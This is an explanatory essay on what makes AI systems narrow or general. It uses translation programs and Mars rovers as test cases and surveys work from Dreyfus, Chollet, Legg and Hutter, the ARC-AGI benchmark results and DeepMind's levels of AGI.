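# Narrow AI systems: what translation programs and Mars rovers show about the limits of AI

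## What makes an AI system narrow or general

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one task or a few closely related ones. Chess programs are the usual example, since the best of them beat every human player but can't do unrelated tasks such as filling in a tax form. General AI can move between different kinds of work, as people do. The pairing became common in the 2000s. According to IBM's guide to the subject, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 2007 book of that name, and contrasted it with what he called "narrow AI". The "narrow" label has encouraged the broader conclusion that AI by its nature can handle only particular tasks or subjects. Translation programs and Mars rovers are good tests of that conclusion, because each does a single job but may have to deal with almost anything while doing it.

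Suppose a tenant in Lisbon pastes a clause of her lease into a program trained only to translate. The program translates it into English, and it does the same with a recipe and a football report, although nobody set it up for those subjects. If she then types, in Portuguese, "Can my landlord do this?", the program translates the question into English instead of answering it, because translations are the only kind of output it can produce.

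Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, works under a similar restriction. Radio signals take minutes to travel between the planets, so its drivers on Earth cannot steer it by hand. For many drives, they send a destination, and the onboard system AutoNav chooses the route, mapping the terrain from camera images and avoiding hazards on ground that people may have seen only from orbit. AutoNav can determine whether the rover will clear a rock but not whether the rock is worth drilling, and operators have no command to request that judgment. Geologists on Earth make that choice, with some help from other software.

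These systems may produce worse results when the subject or landscape is unfamiliar, but they cannot do a different kind of job at all. A *task* here means a kind of job, defined by what the system must produce, such as a translation, a safe route or a chess move. *Subject matter* is what the inputs are about, such as law or football, and it can vary greatly while the task stays the same.

Engineers wrote most of AutoNav's procedures by hand, whereas a modern translation engine is a *neural network* trained on examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. *Training* adjusts those weights. The network processes an example, an algorithm measures the error in the output, and small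 changes to the weights reduce that error. This process repeats across a very large set of examples. A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to predict text. After further training it follows instructions, so a user can ask it for a summary, a computer program or a translation. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on data for a particular task, such as training a general model on a large collection of X-ray images.

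### Four separate scales

Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a model or system that does a single task or a handful of closely similar ones. Their examples include playing chess, identifying animal species and putting the results of a web search in order. This definition concerns only tasks, so a search ranking system counts as narrow even though people search for information on every subject. People also use "narrow" more loosely to suggest that a system has limited inputs, works in predictable surroundings and cannot take on anything new. A system can be narrow in one of these respects and wide in another, so each needs its own scale.

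A system's range of inputs depends on their variety and has little to do with their number. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated between 100 million and 200 million positions a second, according to Shadbolt's *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022). Every position used the same six kinds of piece on the same 64 squares. A translation program's inputs are more varied and can include both leases and love letters.

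When "general" describes the range of tasks an AI system can perform, it has a strong sense and a weak one, and people often switch between them. Goertzel uses the strong sense: artificial general intelligence (AGI) would solve problems in any domain, as a human can. Bengio and colleagues use the weak sense when they apply "general-purpose AI" to existing models that perform a variety of tasks, which a model can do without being AGI. They call these models' abilities "jagged" because the same model may excel on a hard test and fail at something basic.

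Whether a system is narrow or general is separate from how well developers can foresee its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. A city street is surely one. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and leaves them out of its scope. That makes sense if tasks alone decide the classification, because the car's output is always some combination of steering, braking and acceleration, whatever runs into the road. General-purpose systems can face unpredictable surroundings too. Bengio and colleagues list several robot-control models, such as Google's PaLM-E, as general-purpose.

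Another test of generality is whether a system can take on a new task without redesign, which is different from how many tasks it already does. A program that bundled fifty separate routines could do fifty tasks but could not take on another. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) equates generality with adaptability and places it on a continuum from hard-coded responses, through the learning of an animal such as a dog, to human learning. François Chollet, another AI researcher, bases his account of intelligence on a related idea. In AI, however, the developers' method may be adaptable even when the product is not. The learning procedure behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network plays only chess.

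The table below places five systems on the four scales. The weather-bulletin translator is a program like the one the Canadian government once used to translate its forecasts, and "Mars rover" means the rover's driving software. The entries are fairly rough judgements.

| System | Range of inputs | Range of tasks | Unpredictability of surroundings | New task without redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
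| Chess program | Very small: positions on one board | One: choose a move | Low: fixed rules, everything in view | No |
| Weather-bulletin translator | Small: forecasts in a limited vocabulary | One: translate | Low: bulletins keep to a set form | No |
| Modern translation engine | Very wide: text on any subject | One: translate | Moderate: users may type anything, but the text holds still | No, unless retraining counts |
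| Mars rover | Wide: terrain in endless arrangements | One: reach a given point safely | High: unseen ground, slipping wheels, no help nearby | No |
| General language model | Very wide: text on any subject, often images too | Many | Varies: low for summarising a document, high for controlling a robot | Often, by instruction alone |

The usual contrast between the top and bottom rows suggests that inputs and tasks widen together. The translation engine and the rover are exceptions, because each handles wide inputs but performs a single task. The engine is the purer case of broad subject matter, since people write about everything. The rover deals only with rocks, sand and slopes, but the planet varies, which makes it the purer case of unpredictable surroundings.

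An AI system can also be general-purpose while covering a narrow subject. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structures of biological molecules as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to several tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and designing small ring-shaped proteins. Such a model covers a far narrower subject than a translation engine but has a wider range of tasks.

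An AI system can have wide knowledge and still perform only a single task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that translation of human quality on every topic would require knowledge of people's motives, cultural references, sport, technical subjects and much else, with no obvious limit. The task is nonetheless bounded, because a translation system is, in programmers' terms, a function from one string of characters to another, and each request ends when the output string is complete.

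Drexler used this to distinguish two ways of restricting what a system can do. Developers can limit its knowledge, or they can leave its knowledge open and train it for only one task. The weather-bulletin translator is narrow in both ways, while the modern engine is narrow only in the second. More knowledge of chemistry would help the modern engine translate chemistry textbooks, but it would not enable it to work as a chemist. Drexler was concerned with safety, and wanted to show that a system could draw on vast knowledge of the world and still only translate. His argument depends on the training staying focused. Language models train on much the same kind of open-ended text, but developers then teach them to follow all kinds of instructions, so translation is only one of many tasks they are asked to do.

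### The redesign test

The capacity for new tasks is the closest of the four scales to what people mean when they call a system general, and the hardest to apply. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy (2016) classifies a system as domain-specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue cannot learn to sort mail, no matter how often someone demonstrates it, and Watson, an IBM question-answering system, cannot drive a car. An average person needs only some teaching to become a cook, a driver or a babysitter.

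Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed that review boards examine AI research projects and separate ordinary work on limited domains from work that might lead to AGI. In *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argued that fully autonomous machines can never be safe.

Watson is the most useful of Shadbolt's examples because it shows that a system can handle many subjects without being able to handle many kinds of task. In 2011 it beat the best human players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answering clues from many categories of general knowledge. IBM then tried to repeat that success in medicine. According to Shadbolt, the effort produced assistants for routine tasks but nothing like an accomplished physician, who constantly switches between tasks and contexts.

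The test is hard to apply because "redesigning" is vague. Deep Blue would clearly need redesigning to sort mail, since the task requires different software and hardware. The answer is less clear for neural networks. Most leading general-purpose models use a layout called the transformer, which also brought large improvements in machine translation. Developers could keep that layout, replace a translation engine's training examples with a much broader body of text, and end up with a language model. If this retraining counts as teaching, the translation engine passes the test, and so does almost every other neural network. If it counts as redesign, a general model that needs fine-tuning before it can read X-rays fails, at least for that task.

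A reasonable way to decide whether a new task requires changing the system is to look at who has to do the work. Developers who must gather a new data set and retrain the system have changed it, even if its architecture stays the same, whereas a user who only has to describe the task or supply a few examples with the request has not. The tenant cannot turn her translation engine into a legal adviser by asking, because its developers would first have to rebuild much of it. Nor will the engine learn law from the leases it translates, since, as Drexler points out, a system produced by a learning algorithm need not contain that algorithm.

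On this reading, a model is general if people can instruct it to do many different tasks without rebuilding it. Bengio and colleagues also count models that developers must first adapt. Yampolskiy wrote that he had no example of a system that could switch domains. General language models now do so routinely, so they fall outside his domain-specific class, whether or not they count as AGI.

### Weak and strong AI

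Writers sometimes use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI and "strong AI" to mean AGI. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980, used them differently, for two claims about computers and the mind. Strong AI, in his sense, is the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things. Weak AI is the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, because programs can simulate parts of what it does.

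The range of tasks a system can do does not settle whether it has a mind. Searle was willing to grant a machine flawless performance and still deny that it understood anything, so a model that could do every job a person can do might be weak AI by his standard. Someone who believes that simple machines have some slight form of experience could equally hold that a chess program has a mind. Performance tests bear directly on how narrow a system is, because narrowness concerns what it can do, but answering Searle's question about understanding requires other arguments.

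### A limited system and a limit on AI

The tenant's translation engine can translate the clause but cannot tell her whether her landlord is allowed to do what it describes. A general language model can do both, so this is a limit of the engine, not of AI as a whole. Success at twenty tasks does not prove that a model is general, either. It may fail at the next task, and its success may depend heavily on how its developers prepared it for those twenty.

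In the 1930s Alan Turing described a single machine that could compute anything computable, given the right program. Shadbolt calls this the foundation of all modern computing devices. A general-purpose computer is therefore not limited to one task, such as chess or translation. Turing's result leaves open whether one program could do all these things well, and how anyone would write or train it. Shadbolt described the AI systems of 2022 as "singular task-achieving architectures" and expected no general intelligence any time soon, but he did not treat its absence as "an in-principle embargo". His description no longer fits today's general models, but there is still a difference between what current systems lack and what AI could never have.

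People hold three competing views about what separates narrow AI from general AI. The first is that AI never really goes beyond the tasks its builders prepare it for, so a general language model just has more of these tasks than a translation program. The second is that generality is a matter of degree, and that translation programs, Mars rovers and language models have different amounts of it. The third is that all intelligence is specialised, including human intelligence, so an AI system that fails outside its specialty is no different from a person who does.

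## The view that AI is confined to the tasks it is built for

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic case that AI never gets beyond the tasks its builders prepare it for. He set out the general argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Around 1970, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were building programs for *micro-worlds*, domains so small and simplified that a programmer could describe everything in them. They hoped to reach general intelligence by extending and combining these domains. Dreyfus argued that no amount of extending and combining would achieve this. He applied his general argument to the strategy in a long introduction to the book's 1979 edition, reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), and returned to the subject in an essay, *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981).

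### Why micro-worlds do not add up to a world

The most admired of these programs was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. Its domain was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. An operator typed instructions in ordinary English, and the program moved the blocks and answered questions about them. It could work out what "it" referred to, and when the operator told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and then reported that it couldn't. Winograd (1973) described a program that "understands" language in a limited domain, using a built-in model of the subject.

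Dreyfus's best example is a conversation about ownership. The operator typed that the blue pyramid was his, and that he owned blocks that weren't red but nothing that supported a pyramid. He then asked whether he owned the box, and SHRDLU correctly answered no. It had stored the first statement as a fact, turned the second into two rules, and checked the box against them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that "owning" meant nothing more than this in the program. SHRDLU could not recall how it had acquired an object or look for a receipt, and ownership did not affect which blocks it would move.

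Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who championed micro-worlds at MIT, thought that programmers could supply what was missing. They listed what a program would have to know to understand a child, Janet, offering her lollipop in exchange for a ball. The list included time, people, bargaining, begging, stealing, pretending, the causes of anger, and how the value of food compares with that of toys. They admitted that the list seemed endless but believed that it was "only large", and that new concepts would seem less necessary as it grew.

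Dreyfus thought they had no grounds for this belief. Physicists can study a small isolated system and build up from it because, presumably, all physical events follow from lawful relations among the same basic elements. He saw no reason to expect that everyday life could be built up from isolated parts in this way. He called business and the theatre "sub-worlds", which people can take part in only because they already understand a great deal about what others want, promise and pretend. A micro-world requires no such understanding because its designer has removed everything that would call for common sense, so joining even a thousand micro-worlds together would not supply it.

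He found the same pattern in programs that analysed drawings. Adolfo Guzman's program identified solid blocks in a line drawing from the shapes of their corners, and David Waltz extended the method to shadows and cracks. The extension made the method more general, but it still depended on straight lines meeting, so it was useless for a scene full of curved lines.

Dreyfus also didn't think that more facts would solve the problem, because he regarded common sense as mostly know-how. In a lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus (1998) discussed the rule that people don't want a second one of something they already have. The rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as the person who has too many marbles, and most people cope with all of this without having learned a list.

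Another philosopher, John Haugeland, made the argument with a joke in 1985. The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) recounts how he imagined an operator offering SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in the program's vocabulary. When the operator defines it, the program gets stuck on "free", then on "act", then on "people". In February 2026 the blog's author made the same offer to Claude, Anthropic's general language model, after asking it to pretend that it had a blocks world. Claude replied that it had no real way to accept a squirt gun, but offered to add a red block to the table anyway. When the author suggested designating the gun as Claude's, it agreed to the trade and joked about threatening uncooperative pyramids.

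This was one informal conversation, but it bears on Dreyfus's argument. He had written that a program would not understand owning unless it also understood that it could not own anything, and Claude's first reply came fairly close to that. Claude's developers trained a network on text about all of these things at once, rather than writing a small theory of trading and attaching it to a small theory of toys. This fits Dreyfus's claim that the everyday world has to be understood as a whole. He was right that micro-worlds would not combine into an understanding of that world, but he had less reason to think that computers would always have to start from them.

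### Brittle experts

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), both AI researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Feigenbaum had helped to create *expert systems*, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. Many useful tasks are so narrow that a program needs only 50 to 1,000 rules to do them competently. One early system, Dendral, worked out the structure of chemical compounds. For one compound, it used successive layers of chemical knowledge to narrow almost 43 million possible structures to one.

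These programs performed like experts within their specialty but could give absurd answers just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this *brittleness*. They imagined someone describing a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body to a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The program might conclude that the car had measles, because its rules linked spots to diseases and nobody had thought to include the fact that only living things get diseases.

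Their other, more typical example is a factory milling machine with a hole accidentally drilled through its base plate. Most people would see that the machine can still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical program for scheduling the factory's machines could not adapt, because its builders had described each machine at a single level of detail, which did not include whether the base plate was solid. Human competence also declines on unfamiliar problems, but more gradually. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on analogies with leaking pipes, and finally on hitting it.

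Connecting hundreds of expert systems did not produce a broader one. Each team had simplified time, belief and physical space to suit its own task, and reconciling these simplifications would have required the common sense that the programs lacked. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum agreed with Hubert Dreyfus on this point but drew a different conclusion. They estimated that everything people take for granted came to under a million entries, and that writing these down would take about two centuries of labour, spread over a decade, and $50 million. Lenat's Cyc project set out to do this. Once the program contained enough of this knowledge, it was meant to learn the rest by reading.

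Cyc took about 2,000 years of labour and $200 million, and came to hold some 30 million assertions, but the expected acceleration never came. This strongly supports Dreyfus's doubts about writing common sense down as facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum still deserve credit for the idea that broad knowledge would help systems cope with problems outside their specialty. That knowledge came through large neural networks, an approach they had dismissed. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain wishes of researchers seeking an elegant solution.

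### The first-step fallacy

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She described four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts of AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Enthusiasts had hailed Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell used Dreyfus's name for this mistake, the "first-step fallacy", and cited his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She wrote that the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum had always been common sense.

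Mitchell's point is that a narrow success, such as a better chess program, is not evidence that general AI is near. Such a success doesn't show that general AI is impossible either, and she did not argue that machines could never acquire common sense. Occasionally a narrow success does turn out to be a step toward more general systems. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper whose main experiments were on translation, and developers later built general language models on the same design. Those models reused the design rather than the skill at translating, so nobody could have predicted them from a translation score.

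### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet turned the objection into a proposal for how to measure intelligence. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, or by supplying so much training data that almost any new case resembles an old one. Either way, much of the intelligence behind the result is the developers' own.

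One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on about 45,000 years of simulated play and beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore graded systems by how far they generalise, meaning how well they handle new situations. The lowest grade is for programs that do not generalise, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game. *Local generalisation* covers new cases of a familiar task, as when an image classifier labels a new photograph. *Broad generalisation* covers a range of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would have it. *Extreme generalisation* extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier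 ones, and the only examples Chollet could give in 2019 were living things.

The tenant's translation engine shows local generalisation on this scale, however many subjects it covers, because a lease and a love letter are both new cases of the same task. Chollet made the higher levels harder to reach by also considering what the developer knew. A situation may be new to a program but familiar to its developer, who has written in a response to it, so coping with it shows the developer's foresight. Coping with a situation that neither of them has met is better evidence that the program can adapt.

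He defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is roughly how much a system can learn to do, given what it started with and what it has experienced. In simplified form, each task a system masters contributes

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the training examples do not supply. Priors are the relevant information built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task and one needed ten times the priors and experience, it scores a tenth as much. Chollet defined these quantities through the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given result. There is no general method for calculating such lengths, so the formula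 is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way of scoring a particular system.

### The ARC results

Chollet designed a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles involve no language and rely on basic ideas such as objects and counting, which limits how much developers can improve a system's performance by supplying outside knowledge. People find them easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried the private puzzles of the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Every puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

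*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, made up of simple games. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by playing. Human testers could solve all of the games.

For several years the scores supported Chollet's doubts about language models. GPT-3 scored 0% on the original puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet, in an announcement that Willison (2024) quoted, called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before" in that family of models, but noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. Scores on the later versions also started low and then rose, but more quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for two leading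 models on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. The last column below gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from ARC Prize's *Results* for 17 November 2026.

| Test | What the solver must do | Earlier score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
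| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing it | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026) | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for a slightly earlier model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the other, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July.

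That gap is weak evidence that the developers' work, rather than the model's ability, produced the result. The second harness contains no information about the games. It mainly gives the model a better memory, and a person who forgot most of her reasoning after every move would also play worse.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Chollet's measure of efficiency is broader, because it also counts everything relevant that a system knew before the game began, and a large language model starts with an enormous amount of training. Within the game, though, Astra learned from less experience than people did.

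The results of the 2026 contest are more consistent with the idea that developers supply the skill. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports winning scores of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry built on an open language model. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, failed guesses and reusable scripts in files. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so the system had to learn each one as it played. But Frieder attributes the high scores to many separate design and training choices, so people had carefully prepared the system for this kind of test, though not for any particular game.

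ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are predictable and closed-ended and the real world is neither. Dreyfus could fairly have called them micro-worlds. But Winograd wrote SHRDLU's domain into the program, whereas Astra had to work out the rules of each game itself. It is now hard to maintain that AI can do only the tasks its builders prepared it for. One can still defend the weaker claim that preparation matters a great deal and that models may adapt much less well where goals are vague and feedback is slow. General models can also be inconsistent on easy questions.

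### Tasks that might need everything

Some researchers have argued that certain single tasks require the whole of intelligence. They call these tasks *AI-complete*, by analogy with the *NP-complete* problems of computer science. A fast method for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in a very large class quickly, because a program can efficiently convert each of them into the NP-complete problem. Yampolskiy proposed a similar definition, in which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a program can efficiently convert any other problem that people can solve into it. Unrestricted conversation is the usual example, since an interviewer can put almost any problem into words. Most writers use the term more loosely, for tasks that depend on so much general knowledge that nobody could automate them without automating everything else.

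Translation can require knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." The Portuguese word for "dog" is masculine and the word for "window" is feminine, so a translator has to know which one Mary wanted to choose the right pronoun. If the second sentence were "She smashed it", the pronoun would refer to the window instead of the dog. The translator can only tell by knowing what people tend to want and what they tend to smash. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used a similar example to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. With enough ingenuity, someone could presumably turn many other questions about the world into questions about what a pronoun refers to.

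If translation is AI-complete, a program that translates well on every subject must have whatever general intelligence requires, so it cannot be narrow in the sense that matters to Dreyfus. Anyone who believes both that translation is AI-complete and that AI is always narrow must therefore give up one of these beliefs once such a program exists.

When a machine succeeds at a task thought to require general intelligence, people usually decide that the task did not require it. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue then beat the world champion mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and few people now think that chess requires general intelligence. That conclusion was reasonable, but if people draw the same one after every success,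 the claim that AI is narrow can never be wrong, because "narrow" would mean anything a machine can do.

Drexler's distinction between knowledge and task helps explain how a translation engine can be called narrow. Translation could require knowledge of almost everything, and so be AI-complete in the loose sense, while the engine could still only translate. The distinction does not support Dreyfus's doubt that programmers could give a machine that knowledge.

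### From "so far" to "never"

Much of the view's popular appeal rests on the inference that AI is inherently narrow because every AI system so far has been narrow. Turing (1950) replied to an early version of this inference under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". His critics granted that machines could do everything he had described but insisted that no machine would ever do some further thing, such as learn from experience, have a sense of humour or show as much variety of behaviour as a person. They seldom gave reasons, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each "designed for a very limited purpose" and useless for a slightly different one. He compared this to the way English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

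Turing's critics were thinking of machines that nobody had meant to be versatile. A better version of the argument rests on the decades AI researchers spent trying and failing to build general systems. Dreyfus made good use of this record in 1992, when he described AI based on facts and rules as a research programme that had stalled after impressive early results in a limited domain. But people wrote the programs he had in mind by hand, so their failures are good evidence against that method and weak evidence about machines that learn.

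Turing's own explanation has held up less well. He wrote that criticising a machine for lack of variety was just a way of saying that it could not have much storage. A modern translation engine has vastly more storage than any computer of 1950, yet it only translates. Ample storage makes variety possible, but whether a system shows any also depends heavily on how developers train it.

Turing also discussed a much older form of the view. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of a machine that could learn, but added that the Engine could have had this ability anyway. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any digital machine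 that did learn.

The premise that every AI system is narrow is out of date, because general language models do many tasks on instruction. Defenders can keep the premise by treating a general model as a large collection of narrow skills, but then they have to explain how the model handles a game whose rules nobody has told it.

### Objections to a method and objections to machines

Dreyfus conceded in 1992 that no one had proved even rule-based AI impossible. He predicted it would fail because he thought facts and rules were the wrong basis for common sense. Lenat and Feigenbaum, who described brittleness, thought none of the obstacles was insurmountable. All three were discussing particular ways of building AI, as was Chollet (2025) when he said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining (a language model's initial training on huge quantities of text) "has plateaued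 on true generalization". Developers have since put much more effort into training models to reason through problems step by step, so the later ARC scores do not show that he was wrong about pretraining by itself.

Mitchell's fallacy and Chollet's definition are rules about evidence. Under both, an observer should not treat a high score at one task as progress towards general intelligence. This would be good advice whether or not AI had any limits. Chollet has spent years designing tests for machines to pass, which suggests he thinks they could eventually pass them.

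A few of Dreyfus's claims concern machines as such. He wrote that a computer cannot own something "any more than a table can", because it does not belong to the community in which owning makes sense. That may be true, but it concerns a computer's standing among people, not the tasks it can do. For example, a program could draft a flawless contract of sale without being able to own the goods.

His claim about bodies is more substantial. People know an arch as something to walk through and a table as somewhere to eat, and he doubted that a program could capture this knowledge without a human body and appetites. Turing had made a small concession in the same direction. He wrote that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream might sound frivolous but would contribute to other inabilities, such as difficulty making friends with people. Yet language models without bodies have learned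 a great deal about walking and eating from what people write. Claude knew that a large block would fall off a pyramid without ever having stacked one. If some practical knowledge does require a body, that would limit systems that learn only from text, but engineers can give a machine sensors and limbs.

Turing also anticipated the argument that people are not machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He agreed that rules cannot cover every situation. For example, someone may have a rule for a red traffic light and another for a green one, but no rule for when a fault turns on both. However, he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body responds. People might lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour. Similarly, a neural network's calculations follow exact mathematical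 rules, even if its developers never wrote a rule for what to do when both lights come on.

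## The views that generality comes in degrees and that all intelligence is specialised

Many AI researchers place narrow AI and general intelligence on one continuum, which Mitchell considered a fallacy. Some of these researchers have tried to work out how to measure a system's position on it. On this view, a translation program is narrow because its developers designed it that way, and a different design could have made it slightly or much broader.

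### Adding up every environment

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposed the broadest measure. It is based on the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1, so the agent's expected total there, V, lies between 0 and 1.

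The agent's universal intelligence is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K) × V

K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

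Legg and Hutter couldn't give every environment the same weight, since there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A toy case shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments. The specialist plays perfect chess and does nothing else, while the generalist picks up simple patterns but can't play chess. The complexities are invented and far smaller than real ones would be.

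| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a coin that always lands heads | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Find the way out of a small maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Play chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0 |

If all three counted equally, the specialist would win by 1.0 to 0.8. With the weights, the specialist scores 1/64, or about 0.016, and the generalist scores 0.125 + 0.0375, or about 0.163, roughly ten times as much.

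The ranking of the two can reverse again, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a programming language with chess as a built-in command, the chess environment might have a complexity of 2 instead of 6. The specialist would then score 0.25 and beat the generalist. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem and had no elegant way to remove it, but they expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent machines.

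Their own example of a specialist was Deep Blue, which they compared with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. They also pointed out that Kasparov would remain a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

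A translation engine would score about as low as Deep Blue. It would earn rewards only in environments that give them for translations, and an environment full of leases, recipes and football reports would need such a long description that it would carry very little weight. The engine's wide range of subjects would therefore add almost nothing to its score.

Like Chollet's formula, the measure relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the measure's weights. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain deals with information from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might do better.

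### Depth and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They separated how well a system performs from how many tasks it can do, and arranged the two in a grid. Their examples date from 2023, and a later revision of the paper renamed the fourth level.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
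|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Watson, Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
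| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

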